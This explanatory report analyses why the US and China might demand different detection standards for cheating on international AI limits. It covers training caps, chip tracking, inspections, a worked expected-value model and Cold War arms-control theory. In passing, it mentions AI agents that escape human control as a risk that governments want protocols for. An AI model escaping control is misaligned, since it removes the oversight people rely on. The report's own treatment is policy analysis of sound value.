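# Why states differ in their tolerance of undetected cheating on AI limits

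## AI limits, cheating and what a state can see

An AI limit is an agreement between governments to restrict the development or deployment of advanced artificial intelligence. It could cap the size of training runs, for example, or impose a general pause. The debate mostly concerns the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's strongest AI systems. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had announced a limit on AI development.

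Under any agreement to limit AI, as in nuclear arms control, one side could break the terms and the other might find out too late to respond. This report calls such a violation "undetected cheating." No agreement eliminates this risk, so a government that signs one accepts some of it. A government's tolerance is the highest chance of missing a violation at which it still prefers the agreement to having none.

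### What a limit could restrict, and how a state might cheat

Developers make a large AI model in a training run. Thousands of specialised chips, linked in one or more data centres, process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. Outsiders can in principle count the calculations this takes (the "compute"), and the chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, so proposals for AI limits tend to start with training and hardware.

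A training cap would forbid any run above an agreed number of operations. The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a model's developer faces extra duties. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey how governments might check on each other. They treat the size of a run as a stand-in for danger because the science of judging a model's safety is too immature to write into a treaty.

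The obvious way for a state to cheat on a cap is to fill a hidden data centre with smuggled or unreported chips. The site might be on a military base or run under the name of an ordinary business. A less obvious way is for the operator of a declared site to tell inspectors that its chips are running finished models for customers, which is called inference, while some of them train a forbidden model.

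A state could also split the work among many modest sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large runs would push cheats to do this, and they give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that might take part. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. If the cap were 10^26 operations, 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to reach it, which would give inspectors plenty of time. Twenty such sites working together would need about 29 days, plus the time lost to slow connections. Newer chips would shorten both times.

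Governments might instead limit chips, by capping how many each side holds or requiring each side to register where they are. Cheating would then mean smuggling chips, producing them without reporting it, or secretly moving them out of a building after inspectors have counted them. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a covert site may be hard to find.

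Automated AI research is harder to monitor. The term covers AI systems that design and train their successors, and a limit might cap how much of this a developer allows or require people to approve each step. From outside, the work looks like ordinary programming. Some of it may also need very little computing power, so if an agreement forbids it, a violation may involve only a few servers and some notes. If the agreement allows it, the research can weaken the other limits without anybody breaking a rule, because a team that finds a way to train the same model with half the compute has in effect doubled every training cap in force.

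Limits on deployment would govern what happens to a finished model. Governments could agree that no developer releases a model before it passes certain tests, or that no military lets one launch an attack by itself. A state could cheat by showing inspectors a harmless model and running another in private. Scher and Thiergart say that one of the main difficulties in testing a rival's AI is knowing that the model being tested is the one in use. A model's weights are a set of files, so a state can copy them and keep the copy elsewhere.

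### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring is collecting information about what the other side does. Verification is judging, from that information and whatever else a government knows, whether the other side complies. (Writers on AI often use "verification" for both.) Suppose US satellites photograph a new windowless complex in Inner Mongolia with its own substation and rows of cooling units. Taking the photographs is monitoring, and it shows that somebody has built a large data centre. Two competent analysts can still disagree about whether the site breaks a training cap, since the chips inside may be running a shopping app's chatbot instead.

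In their 1972 treaties, US and Soviet negotiators used the term "national technical means" for satellites, sensors and other collection that a state runs without the other side's help. Satellites are the standard example, and their major advantage is that a state can use them without asking permission. Their major weakness for monitoring AI is that they can show a large building and a heavy power supply but not the calculations inside. Scher and Thiergart think even detailed readings of power use probably would not show what was being computed if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise a training run.

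Intrusive inspection is monitoring that needs access to the other side's sites, machines, records or staff. In the simplest case, foreign inspectors enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start doing this now if they were willing, whereas most of the cleverer methods that Scher and Thiergart survey need years of research. To learn what the chips are doing, and not just where they are, inspectors need deeper access, such as to the machines themselves or logs of their work, and the inspected state may worry about what else they will learn.

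Satellite imagery and human sources work better together. Inspectors can use satellite images to work out which building to ask about, and an employee who talks can tell them which room. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblowers and interviews are likely to be effective across a wide range of rules, although researchers in this field tend to look to hardware for answers.

### Why something can always get through

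Part of the reason is that small gaps add up. Inspectors can check a declared site by having the operator show what its chips did, then working out whether the unexplained hours are enough for a forbidden run. If they can explain 95 per cent of the hours at a site with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5 per cent is equivalent to 5,000 chips. On the figures above, those chips would need 19 months to reach the cap, so the gap at one site seems tolerable. But if a country has twenty such sites, their combined unexplained hours are enough for a forbidden run in about a month, provided that the cheater can link the chips efficiently.

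Inspectors also have to decide how suspicious a reading must be before they flag a site. If their test wrongly flags one honest site in a hundred, checking a thousand honest sites will lead them to accuse about ten innocent operators. A less sensitive test would reduce these false accusations but miss more real violations.

Detection probability also depends on timing, because here it means the chance that a state finds a violation in time to respond to it. Inspectors who discover a secret missile factory may still be able to stop the missiles. If they discover a training run a month after it ended, the trained model already exists and fits on some hard drives.

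Despite these difficulties, Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the states under scrutiny. They are more pessimistic about proving that known data centres are not carrying out a large training run, partly because training methods keep improving and partly because some checks need computing facilities that both sides trust. Engineers have since begun to build trial systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips that repeats some of the recorded work to see whether the results match. Amodo sells its expertise in this area, so it has reason to be optimistic, and one rack is far from a national inspection system. Even Amodo recommends combining such tools with intelligence, whistleblowers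 and audits.

### Where things stood in December 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading US AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,171 signatures in one early count, and the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They argued that society may need to buy time, while every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the option to pause but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause."

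Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the main American voice in the talks with China, saw the developers' position differently and said in September that the labs could slow their work whenever they liked, according to the Hong Kong financial daily 信報, in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He had just met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and wanted the two countries to work out protocols on AI agents that escape control and on non-state groups that misuse AI.

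Later that week Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their announcements differ mainly in the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The agreement had little substance, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US-China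 AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Bessent set out his aims for the next stage in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings and keep the technology under human control. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, public statements still had not made clear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

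Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the nearest thing so far to an AI limit, since it would restrict one use of the technology. Its scope is uncertain because Bessent said at one point that it covers "any military decisions" and at another that it covers only "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. It would also be very hard to check, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation before acting on it.

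The competition continued before and after the meeting. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American labs needed to keep their lead.

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place as a separate meeting or produced anything. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round as set for that month, in a caption to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next.

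Neither government has announced a cap on training, a limit on chips or automated research, or a right to inspect the other's AI sites. The incident channel is no substitute for inspection, because it depends on each government choosing to report its own problems. Such reports could be valuable if a model escapes control, but a government that is hiding a training run will not report it. Exchanging test methods would help each side examine its own models but would reveal little about models the other side keeps secret.

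If Washington and Beijing negotiated a real limit on AI, each would have to decide how good detection must be. Even if both accepted the same text, saw the same satellite pictures and inspection reports, and agreed that one hidden training run in ten would escape notice, one might sign while the other refused. Why would they demand different standards?

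## How much undetected cheating a state can accept

The following calculation uses made-up numbers to illustrate how two governments can come to demand different standards. The two states in it do not stand for the United States and China.

A state can compare each possible outcome with having no agreement. If the rival complies, the state gains G, the value of mutual restraint. If the rival cheats and the state finds out in time, the deal ends and the state gains nothing. If the rival cheats and the state misses it, the state loses L, because it held back while the rival pressed ahead. The calculation also depends on c, the state's estimate of the chance that the rival will cheat, and d, the detection probability.

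The state expects to gain (1 − c)G from compliance and to lose c(1 − d)L from violations it misses. It accepts the agreement when

(1 − c)G ≥ c(1 − d)L

The lowest detection probability it can accept is therefore

d = 1 − (1 − c)G / (cL)

or zero if that figure is negative. The fraction (1 − c)G / (cL) is the state's tolerance, up to a maximum of 1.

### A worked example

State A would gain 10 from the rival's compliance and lose 100 from a missed violation, and it puts the chance of cheating at 0.5. Without monitoring, its expected gain is 5 and its expected loss is 50, so it can tolerate missing one violation in ten and needs a detection probability of 0.9. State B would also gain 10 but would lose only 40, and it puts the chance of cheating at 0.2. Without monitoring, its expected gain and expected loss are both 8, so it can sign even if it has no chance of catching the rival.

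| | G | L | c | Lowest acceptable d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| State A, if it trusted the rival more | 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| State A, if it had less to lose | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| State A, if it had more to gain | 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| State B | 10 | 40 | 0.2 | 0 |

If monitoring would miss one hidden training run in ten, both states sign, but the detection probability of 0.9 only just meets A's requirement. If A feared a loss of 200 instead of 100, it would need 0.95 and would refuse. Even a small rise in B's estimate of cheating, from 0.2 to 0.25, would make it less tolerant, and it would then need a detection probability of 0.25.

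The belief about the rival and the feared loss reinforce each other because their effects on tolerance multiply. Giving A the more trusting belief makes its tolerance four times as large and lowers its detection requirement by 0.3. Giving it the smaller loss makes its tolerance two and a half times as large and lowers the requirement by 0.15. Making both changes turns A into B, which tolerates ten times as much (100 per cent instead of 10) and needs no detection. The requirement therefore falls by 0.9, twice the sum of the separate reductions.

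If A instead came to think that the rival would cheat with a probability of 0.8, it would need a detection probability of 0.975 rather than 0.9. Inspectors would have to cut their misses from one violation in ten to one in forty.

### Required and believed detection

The formula gives the chance of detecting cheating that a state requires. Before signing, the state has to compare this with the chance it believes it has, based on its judgment of its own satellites, spies and inspectors. Suppose two governments both require 0.9, but one thinks the proposed inspections would give it a 0.95 chance and the other thinks 0.8. The first signs and the second refuses, although they fear cheating equally.

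A state can also be wrong about its chance of detecting cheating. If State A believes the chance is 0.95 and it is really 0.6, State A will sign an agreement that leaves it worse off by 15 on average, by its own estimates of the other inputs.

In 1979 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale for the intelligence agencies' confidence in their monitoring (O'Neill, 1991, *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*). "High confidence" meant a 90 to 100 per cent probability of detecting a violation, and "low" confidence meant 10 to 50 per cent. State A would need monitoring at the bottom of the "high" band.

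States tend to describe how much detection they require in slogans. *Verification*, a 1980s study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, contrasts the US arms control agency, which called verification "the critical element of arms control", with a Soviet statement in favour of only as much as was "truly necessary". The study also observes that some states had continued to see a need for much more verifiability than the available methods could provide. If so, better sensors alone may not bring agreement, because states can raise their requirements as sensors improve.

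The causes of disagreement between states affect different parts of the calculation. Beliefs about the rival's intentions mainly affect c. So does the rival government's control over its AI companies, since a company might break a limit that its government meant to keep. Downs, Rocke and Siverson's *Arms Races and Cooperation* lists such control problems separately from imperfect intelligence as a source of uncertainty in arms races.

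The size of the AI lead and beliefs about whether AI will be decisive mainly affect L. They can also change G, because a state that expects to win a race may see little benefit in limiting it. Secrecy lowers believed detection, since a closed country is harder to watch. Intrusive inspection can raise it, but the inspected state gains less from the agreement if inspectors might learn its military secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) centres its model on this problem.

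A government that distrusts its intelligence agencies will believe it is less able to detect cheating. Worst-case estimates can do more damage because they may raise c and L while also lowering the government's confidence in detection. Domestic politics helps determine whose estimates the government relies on.

### How detection changes the rival's behaviour

The formula's most serious simplification is that it treats c as fixed. A rival that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat, so c should fall as d rises. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) distinguishes models that assume probabilities for an adversary's moves, as this formula does, from game theory, which derives them from the situation both sides face.

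Deterrence can greatly reduce the detection probability a state needs. Suppose that State A's estimate of 0.5 for c consists of a 0.2 chance that the rival will cheat whatever happens and a 0.3 chance that it will cheat unless the detection probability is at least 0.7. Once detection reaches 0.7, c drops to 0.2, and A then needs a detection probability of only 0.6. It can therefore sign at 0.7 rather than 0.9. If A thought that nothing would deter the rival, it would still need 0.9.

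*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, models a state deciding how large a seismic signal must be before it accuses its partner of breaking a limit on nuclear tests. The state does not know whether the partner always complies, always violates, or violates unless inspections are good enough. If inspections can probably deter the partner, the state should set its threshold to do so. The case for verifying at all weakens as the partner becomes more likely to be one that always complies. If the partner certainly won't comply willingly and inspections probably won't deter it, the best policy amounts to having no treaty.

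Weissenberger was writing as the Cold War ended, when some American specialists had begun to call for less emphasis on verification. Weissenberger thought the main reason was that Americans had changed their view of Soviet power and intentions. In this report's terms, L and c had both fallen.

How much detection deters cheating is disputed. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, attributed the relaxed verification standards of the 1970s partly to an assumption that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations. A government that rejects this assumption will see little reason to lower c when monitoring improves, so it will keep demanding a high d.

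Better verification technology also does not necessarily lead to more detection. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) examines when an agreement is desirable under imperfect verification and what sustains it without an outside enforcer. One paradoxical result is that the better the verification technology is, the less often a state will use it.

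For example, suppose a rival will comply as long as it faces a 0.6 chance of detection. A sensor that catches 60 per cent of violations has to run all the time, while one that catches 90 per cent needs to run only two-thirds of the time, on a schedule the rival cannot predict. A government that dislikes the expense may run the better sensor no more than that, which leaves the chance of detection, d, at 0.6. It may even want to stop inspecting once the rival complies, but the rival would then have a reason to cheat. Weissenberger avoids this problem by assuming that the inspecting state keeps its word about how it will inspect.

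### False alarms and what follows a violation

The formula leaves out false alarms. In a 1991 paper, O'Neill objects to rating monitoring by detection probability (d) alone, because a state could achieve a perfect d by accusing its rival every time, whatever the evidence, and the treaty would then collapse.

Suppose that a false accusation ends the agreement and wipes out the gain from it. State A could raise its detection probability from 0.9 to 0.95 by accepting weaker evidence as proof. If A then wrongly accused an honest rival 20 per cent of the time, it would still benefit, with an expected gain of 4 against an expected loss of 2.5. If the rate of false accusation were 60 per cent, the expected gain would fall to 2, below the expected loss, and A would have to refuse an agreement that it could have accepted under the stricter standard of evidence.

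Beliefs about the rival matter again when an alarm goes off. Suppose both states use a system that raises an alarm for 90 per cent of violations and 10 per cent of honest behaviour. After an alarm, State A, which initially put the chance of cheating at 50 per cent, should be 90 per cent sure that the rival has cheated. State B, which started at 20 per cent, should be only about 69 per cent sure, even though both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

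O'Neill uses this rule to show that a better system can produce more ambiguous evidence, because the rival is less likely to have dared to cheat. Suppose a better system raises an alarm for 95 per cent of violations and only 5 per cent of honest behaviour, and that it cuts the chance of cheating to 5 per cent. If the alarm is raised, there is then only an even chance that the rival has cheated. In the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration asked for verification that would leave little ambiguity. O'Neill thinks they should instead have asked how well the system deterred violations and avoided false accusations.

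The formula also assumes that catching the rival undoes the harm, which may be too optimistic for AI. If inspectors halt a training run near its end, the cheater may keep a partly trained model and whatever its engineers have learned. If State A still lost 5 when it caught the rival cheating, the detection probability it requires would rise from 0.9 to about 0.95. If it lost 10, it would need to be certain of catching the rival, and if it lost any more, it would refuse the agreement even with perfect detection.

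Punishment could deter cheating that detection alone would not. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that more demanding agreements need stronger punishments because they make cheating more tempting. In their example of a trade agreement, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. They think states have a good record of keeping treaties partly because states choose undemanding ones. If the same holds for AI, a long pause might have a larger G than a loose training cap, but also a higher c.

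A state that suspects cheating can also respond gradually. Downs and Rocke (1990), in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, study how states try to slow arms races and maintain agreements through their actions, without relying on formal talks. In an earlier article, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, they simulated an arms race in which each side has a biased view of what the other is doing. The best strategy depended on how likely a state thought its rival was to return a cooperative gesture, answer with a smaller one, or keep building. A larger bias than they assumed would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible.

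A state that suspects cheating may not have to choose between ignoring it and leaving the agreement. If the state can relax its own compliance a little and watch what happens, its loss from a missed violation may be smaller than the formula's L. This probably works better for missile numbers, which change over years, than for a single training run that could produce a dangerous model before the other side has responded.

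### Whose numbers?

People within a government can disagree, although the discussion so far has given each state one set of beliefs. SIPRI asks whether the Soviet Union was demonstrating its compliance with an arms treaty to the US president or to the Senate. Suppose a president thinks the rival will cheat with a probability of 0.2 and the legislature thinks 0.5, while both share State A's view of the stakes. The president needs a detection probability of 0.6 and the legislature needs 0.9. If the agreement needs the consent of both, the detection probability must be at least 0.9. Using the average of their beliefs would lower the requirement to about 0.81, which would satisfy the president but not the legislature.

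Nobody can measure most of these inputs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Moscow offered three. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than findings from seismology, and Daley expects the same of AI limits. Technical evidence would still narrow the argument, because instruments have known limits and engineers can measure false-alarm rates.

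Engineers could estimate part of d by staging mock violations and counting how many inspectors find. They have no such test for c, which depends on what another government would do if it thought nobody was watching.

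## What a state believes about its rival's intentions

State A needs a 0.9 probability of detecting cheating if it thinks there is a 0.5 chance that its rival will cheat, but only 0.6 if it thinks the chance is 0.2. Its estimate of that chance depends on what it thinks the rival wants, and people who study the same rival often disagree about this. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described two views that divided Americans over the Soviet Union, which he called the deterrence model and the spiral model.

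### Two explanations for a build-up

In the deterrence model, the rival wants more than it has and builds up its forces so that it can take it. It looks for signs that its opponents are weak or lack resolve, and it tests them, usually over something small. If they give way, it concludes that they will do so again and demands more. Firmness convinces it that it would lose, so it backs off. The standard example is the 1930s, when Britain and France let Hitler rearm and take territory from his neighbours and still ended up at war with him.

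In the spiral model, both sides would settle for what they have if they could be sure of keeping it. No world government protects them, so each arms for its own safety. But weapons that protect one side usually threaten the other, which then arms too. Jervis added that leaders know their own intentions are peaceful and assume the rival knows it too. When the rival arms, they cannot see what it has to fear, so they conclude that it is planning an attack. Pressure makes a frightened rival build faster, while concessions may calm it. The standard example is the arms race before the First World War.

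Suppose China starts building a data centre several times larger than any it already has. Two American officials could explain this differently, and both explanations would fit the evidence. An official who holds the deterrence model would see an attempt to overtake the United States, while a colleague who holds the spiral model would see an attempt not to fall further behind, because Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022.

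Jervis thought neither model was right in general. Firmness can stop an aggressor, but it frightens a state that only wants to be safe, so the best policy depends on which kind of rival a state faces. He thought much of the American argument about deterrence was really a disagreement about Soviet intentions.

### How much detection each model requires

In the deterrence model, a rival signs an agreement hoping to get ahead while others hold back. It looks for weak points in the inspection system and cheats there. If State A thinks its rival is like this and puts the chance of cheating at 0.8, it needs a detection probability of 0.975. It will also want inspections to start before it slows its own laboratories, since such a rival would exploit any delay.

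If State A instead thinks its rival is mainly frightened, it might put the chance of cheating at 0.1. It then needs to catch only one violation in ten. It can also begin to hold back while engineers are still improving the monitoring, because it does not expect the rival to rush to cheat before they finish.

The spiral model also implies that a state can demand too much inspection. Suppose that inspections would detect cheating with a probability of 0.5, and that the rival would cheat with a probability of 0.1. State A's expected gain is 9 and its expected loss is 5, so it would sign. Now suppose that A insists on the right to search any building at any time, which raises the detection probability to 0.8. The rival suspects that A is collecting targets for an attack and starts a secret project as insurance, which raises the probability of cheating to 0.4. A's expected gain falls to 6 and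 its expected loss rises to 8, so the agreement is worse for A even though detection has improved.

An honest state may refuse inspections because it has military secrets to protect, so refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. Someone who holds the deterrence model would reject the example above because they think a rival who fears inspectors probably has something to hide.

American and Soviet officials argued from premises close to these two models. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* describes the Americans as assuming that states sign treaties while keeping the option of breaking them, so only a record of compliance could create confidence. The Soviets held that states sign treaties intending to keep them, so confidence exists from the start and only violations can erode it. In Washington, distrust of the Soviets was nearly compulsory. Even William Colby, a former CIA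 director who campaigned for arms agreements, said that the first fundamental was not to trust the Russians. The Soviet premise suited a government that did not want foreign inspectors, so it is poor evidence of what Soviet leaders privately believed.

### Why the same evidence leaves analysts apart

More evidence might seem the obvious way to settle such a disagreement. Suppose two analysts study satellite pictures of a data centre that nobody can explain. Before they saw it, the first put the chance that the rival was cheating at 0.2 and the second put it at 0.6. They agree that such a site would turn up with a probability of 0.6 if the rival were cheating and 0.3 if it were not, so the discovery is twice as likely under cheating. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, their new estimates are:

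First analyst: (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.33

Second analyst: (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.75

Both analysts have become more suspicious, yet the gap between them has grown slightly, from 0.40 to 0.42. With State A's stakes, the detection probability the first analyst requires rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the second's from about 0.93 to 0.97. If the proposed inspections offer a 0.9 chance of detecting cheating, the first still recommends signing and the second still recommends refusing.

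Enough evidence of this kind would bring the two estimates together. If satellites found two more such sites, each an independent piece of evidence, the estimates would rise to 0.67 and 0.92. But they will converge only if the analysts agree about what the evidence means. The first analyst might decide that a country with a booming AI industry would build such sites whether or not it was cheating. The pictures would then not be evidence of cheating, and that analyst's estimate would stay at 0.2.

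SIPRI describes a hypothetical Cold War case in which a state moves an agreed number of missile launchers around a much larger number of shelters. The state regularly opens some of the shelters at random so that the other side's satellites can count the launchers inside. Although this is about as objective as monitoring gets, the count can be statistically consistent with both the agreed number of launchers and a larger, illegal one, so analysts on each side of the argument can treat it as confirmation of their view.

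A record of successful monitoring can fail to reassure for a similar reason. The American verification specialist Amrom Katz argued that the United States had been able to watch Soviet missile forces because the Soviet Union had not made it impossible. Past success therefore could not show how well American intelligence would do against missiles that the Soviets really tried to hide. Katz had a point, but his argument could be used to dismiss any such record, however long.

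Close monitoring can even make good behaviour less informative about a rival's intentions. SIPRI describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers but could closely watch only one. Both workers produced the same amount. When the supervisors had to choose which one needed more watching, almost all of them chose the one they had already been watching, apparently because that worker might have performed only under observation. Students in a laboratory are very different from governments, but the same reasoning applies. If a rival complies for ten years under inspections that would catch nine violations in ten, its record is weak evidence of what it would do under inspections that would catch only three in ten.

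Trust can be just as resistant to evidence. Stalin was so sure that Hitler would keep to their non-aggression pact that he ignored obvious preparations for the German invasion in 1941.

### Signals that a cheat would not send

A rival that wants to prove its good faith needs to do something that a cheat would not do. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains how this works between trustworthy states, which prefer to return cooperation, and untrustworthy ones, which prefer to exploit it. Neither kind can see directly which kind it faces, and each will cooperate only if it trusts the other enough. Promises do not build that trust, because both kinds of state would make them. A gesture can build it if a trustworthy state is willing to make the gesture and an untrustworthy one would lose more by making it than it could gain from the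 resulting trust.

A government could try to show its rival that it intends to comply by opening its largest data centres to foreign inspectors before it signs anything. An honest government might lose 5 by exposing commercial secrets but gain 10 from the agreement that followed, so it would open the sites. A government that planned to use them for a secret training run might gain 30 by deceiving its rival but lose 40 by exposing the project, so it would keep them shut. If it would lose only 20, it would open them too, and the rival could not tell it from an honest government.

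Real gestures seldom distinguish honest states from cheats so reliably. Suppose that an honest rival would open its sites with a probability of 0.8, and one planning to cheat would do so with a probability of 0.2. If State A sees the sites open, its estimate of the probability of cheating should fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the detection probability it requires falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The requirement falls by this much even though opening the sites may not have improved the agreement's inspections at all.

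Kydd uses this theory to explain how the Cold War ended. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A government that planned to invade Western Europe would have had a strong reason to keep the tanks.

Costly signals only work on people who are prepared to revise their beliefs. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state for most of the 1950s, thought that communist governments were essentially evil. SIPRI cites a study of his public statements that found no correlation between Soviet behaviour and his attitude to the Soviet Union. A friendlier faction in Moscow could probably have done little to persuade him. Extreme distrust would have much the same effect even on someone who followed Bayes' rule perfectly. An official who starts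 out 99 per cent sure that a rival is cheating will still be 96 per cent sure after the rival opens its data centres to inspection.

### Would better monitoring make intentions irrelevant?

Some writers think that governments can avoid this whole argument. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a safety pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she thinks could work without trust between the two countries. The arithmetic supports her up to a point. For a given detection probability, a state can sign as long as it thinks the chance of cheating is no higher than

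G / (G + (1 − d)L)

With State A's stakes, raising the detection probability from 0.9 to 0.99 raises this limit from 0.5 to about 0.91, so A could sign even if it expected the rival to cheat nine times out of ten. People who hold the spiral model and people who hold the deterrence model could then support the same treaty while still disagreeing about the rival's intentions.

However, monitoring this good is rarely available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It relies mainly on verification to address the fear of secret projects, and it is optimistic about finding the vast majority of AI chips. Even so, a MIRI author guesses that the equivalent of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 chips would escape monitoring. If a cheat could link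 them efficiently, reaching a cap of 10^26 operations would take more than nine months with 10,000 chips and less than six days with 500,000.

Research is even harder to check. MIRI cites early evidence that developers tested about two-thirds of recent improvements in AI methods with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. It suggests placing auditors inside AI companies, but says it has not settled on how to define the research it wants to forbid or on an overall method for verifying a ban.

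MIRI expects governments to accept very invasive inspections once their leaders believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. They might, since shared fear can override a lot of suspicion. Without that fear, a government that thinks its rival is hostile will be especially reluctant to let the rival's inspectors in, so monitoring that could replace trust is hardest to get when trust is low.

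### What Americans and Chinese say about each other

A common American view is that China would break any deal. MIRI attributes this objection to unnamed critics: "China always breaks its word on international agreements!" The critics may be right about some agreements, but their claim doesn't distinguish treaties that suited China from those that did not.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency said that Chinese AI laboratories were systematically extracting data from American competitors, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The practice, called distillation, involves training one model on another's answers. China's commerce ministry defended it as standard in the industry. American officials also allege that China sends spies to unofficial AI talks between academics and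 retired officials. An official who already holds the deterrence model will probably count all this as evidence, but it doesn't show that China would violate an AI treaty, since no such treaty exists.

Donald Trump objects to a deal more because the US is ahead than because China might cheat. Two days after his September summit with Xi, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI companies to slow down, but he called the possibility that China might choose not to slow down the "toughest dilemma."

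Other Americans sound less certain that China is the obstacle. Bessent warned in November against illusions about the two countries' differences, but he also wanted talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as ChinaTechNews reported. His warning fits the deterrence model, while his aim for the talks fits the spiral model. Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators had asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on advanced AI with Xi, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that all 17 were Democrats and that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause.

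Chinese commentators mostly describe American talk of limits as containment. The state-run newspaper Global Times ran a series of such articles in September. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, who thought American companies were calling for a slowdown because Chinese models had improved quickly: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Another trade researcher, Zhou Mi, said the United States assumes other countries will do to it what it would do to them, which is close to Jervis's psychological argument.

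Global Times chooses experts who suit the government's line, so these quotations are better evidence of the official position than of private opinion. The foreign ministry was less specific. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI.

Amodei's essay of 12 September gave Chinese readers some grounds for suspicion. It called for a global slowdown, but it also urged Washington to keep advanced chips from China, stop sales of chip-making equipment and crack down on distillation. China already had only about a seventh of America's computing power, according to an estimate in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe might write such an essay, but so might someone who wanted to keep China behind, so the essay is weak evidence of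 either motive. Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

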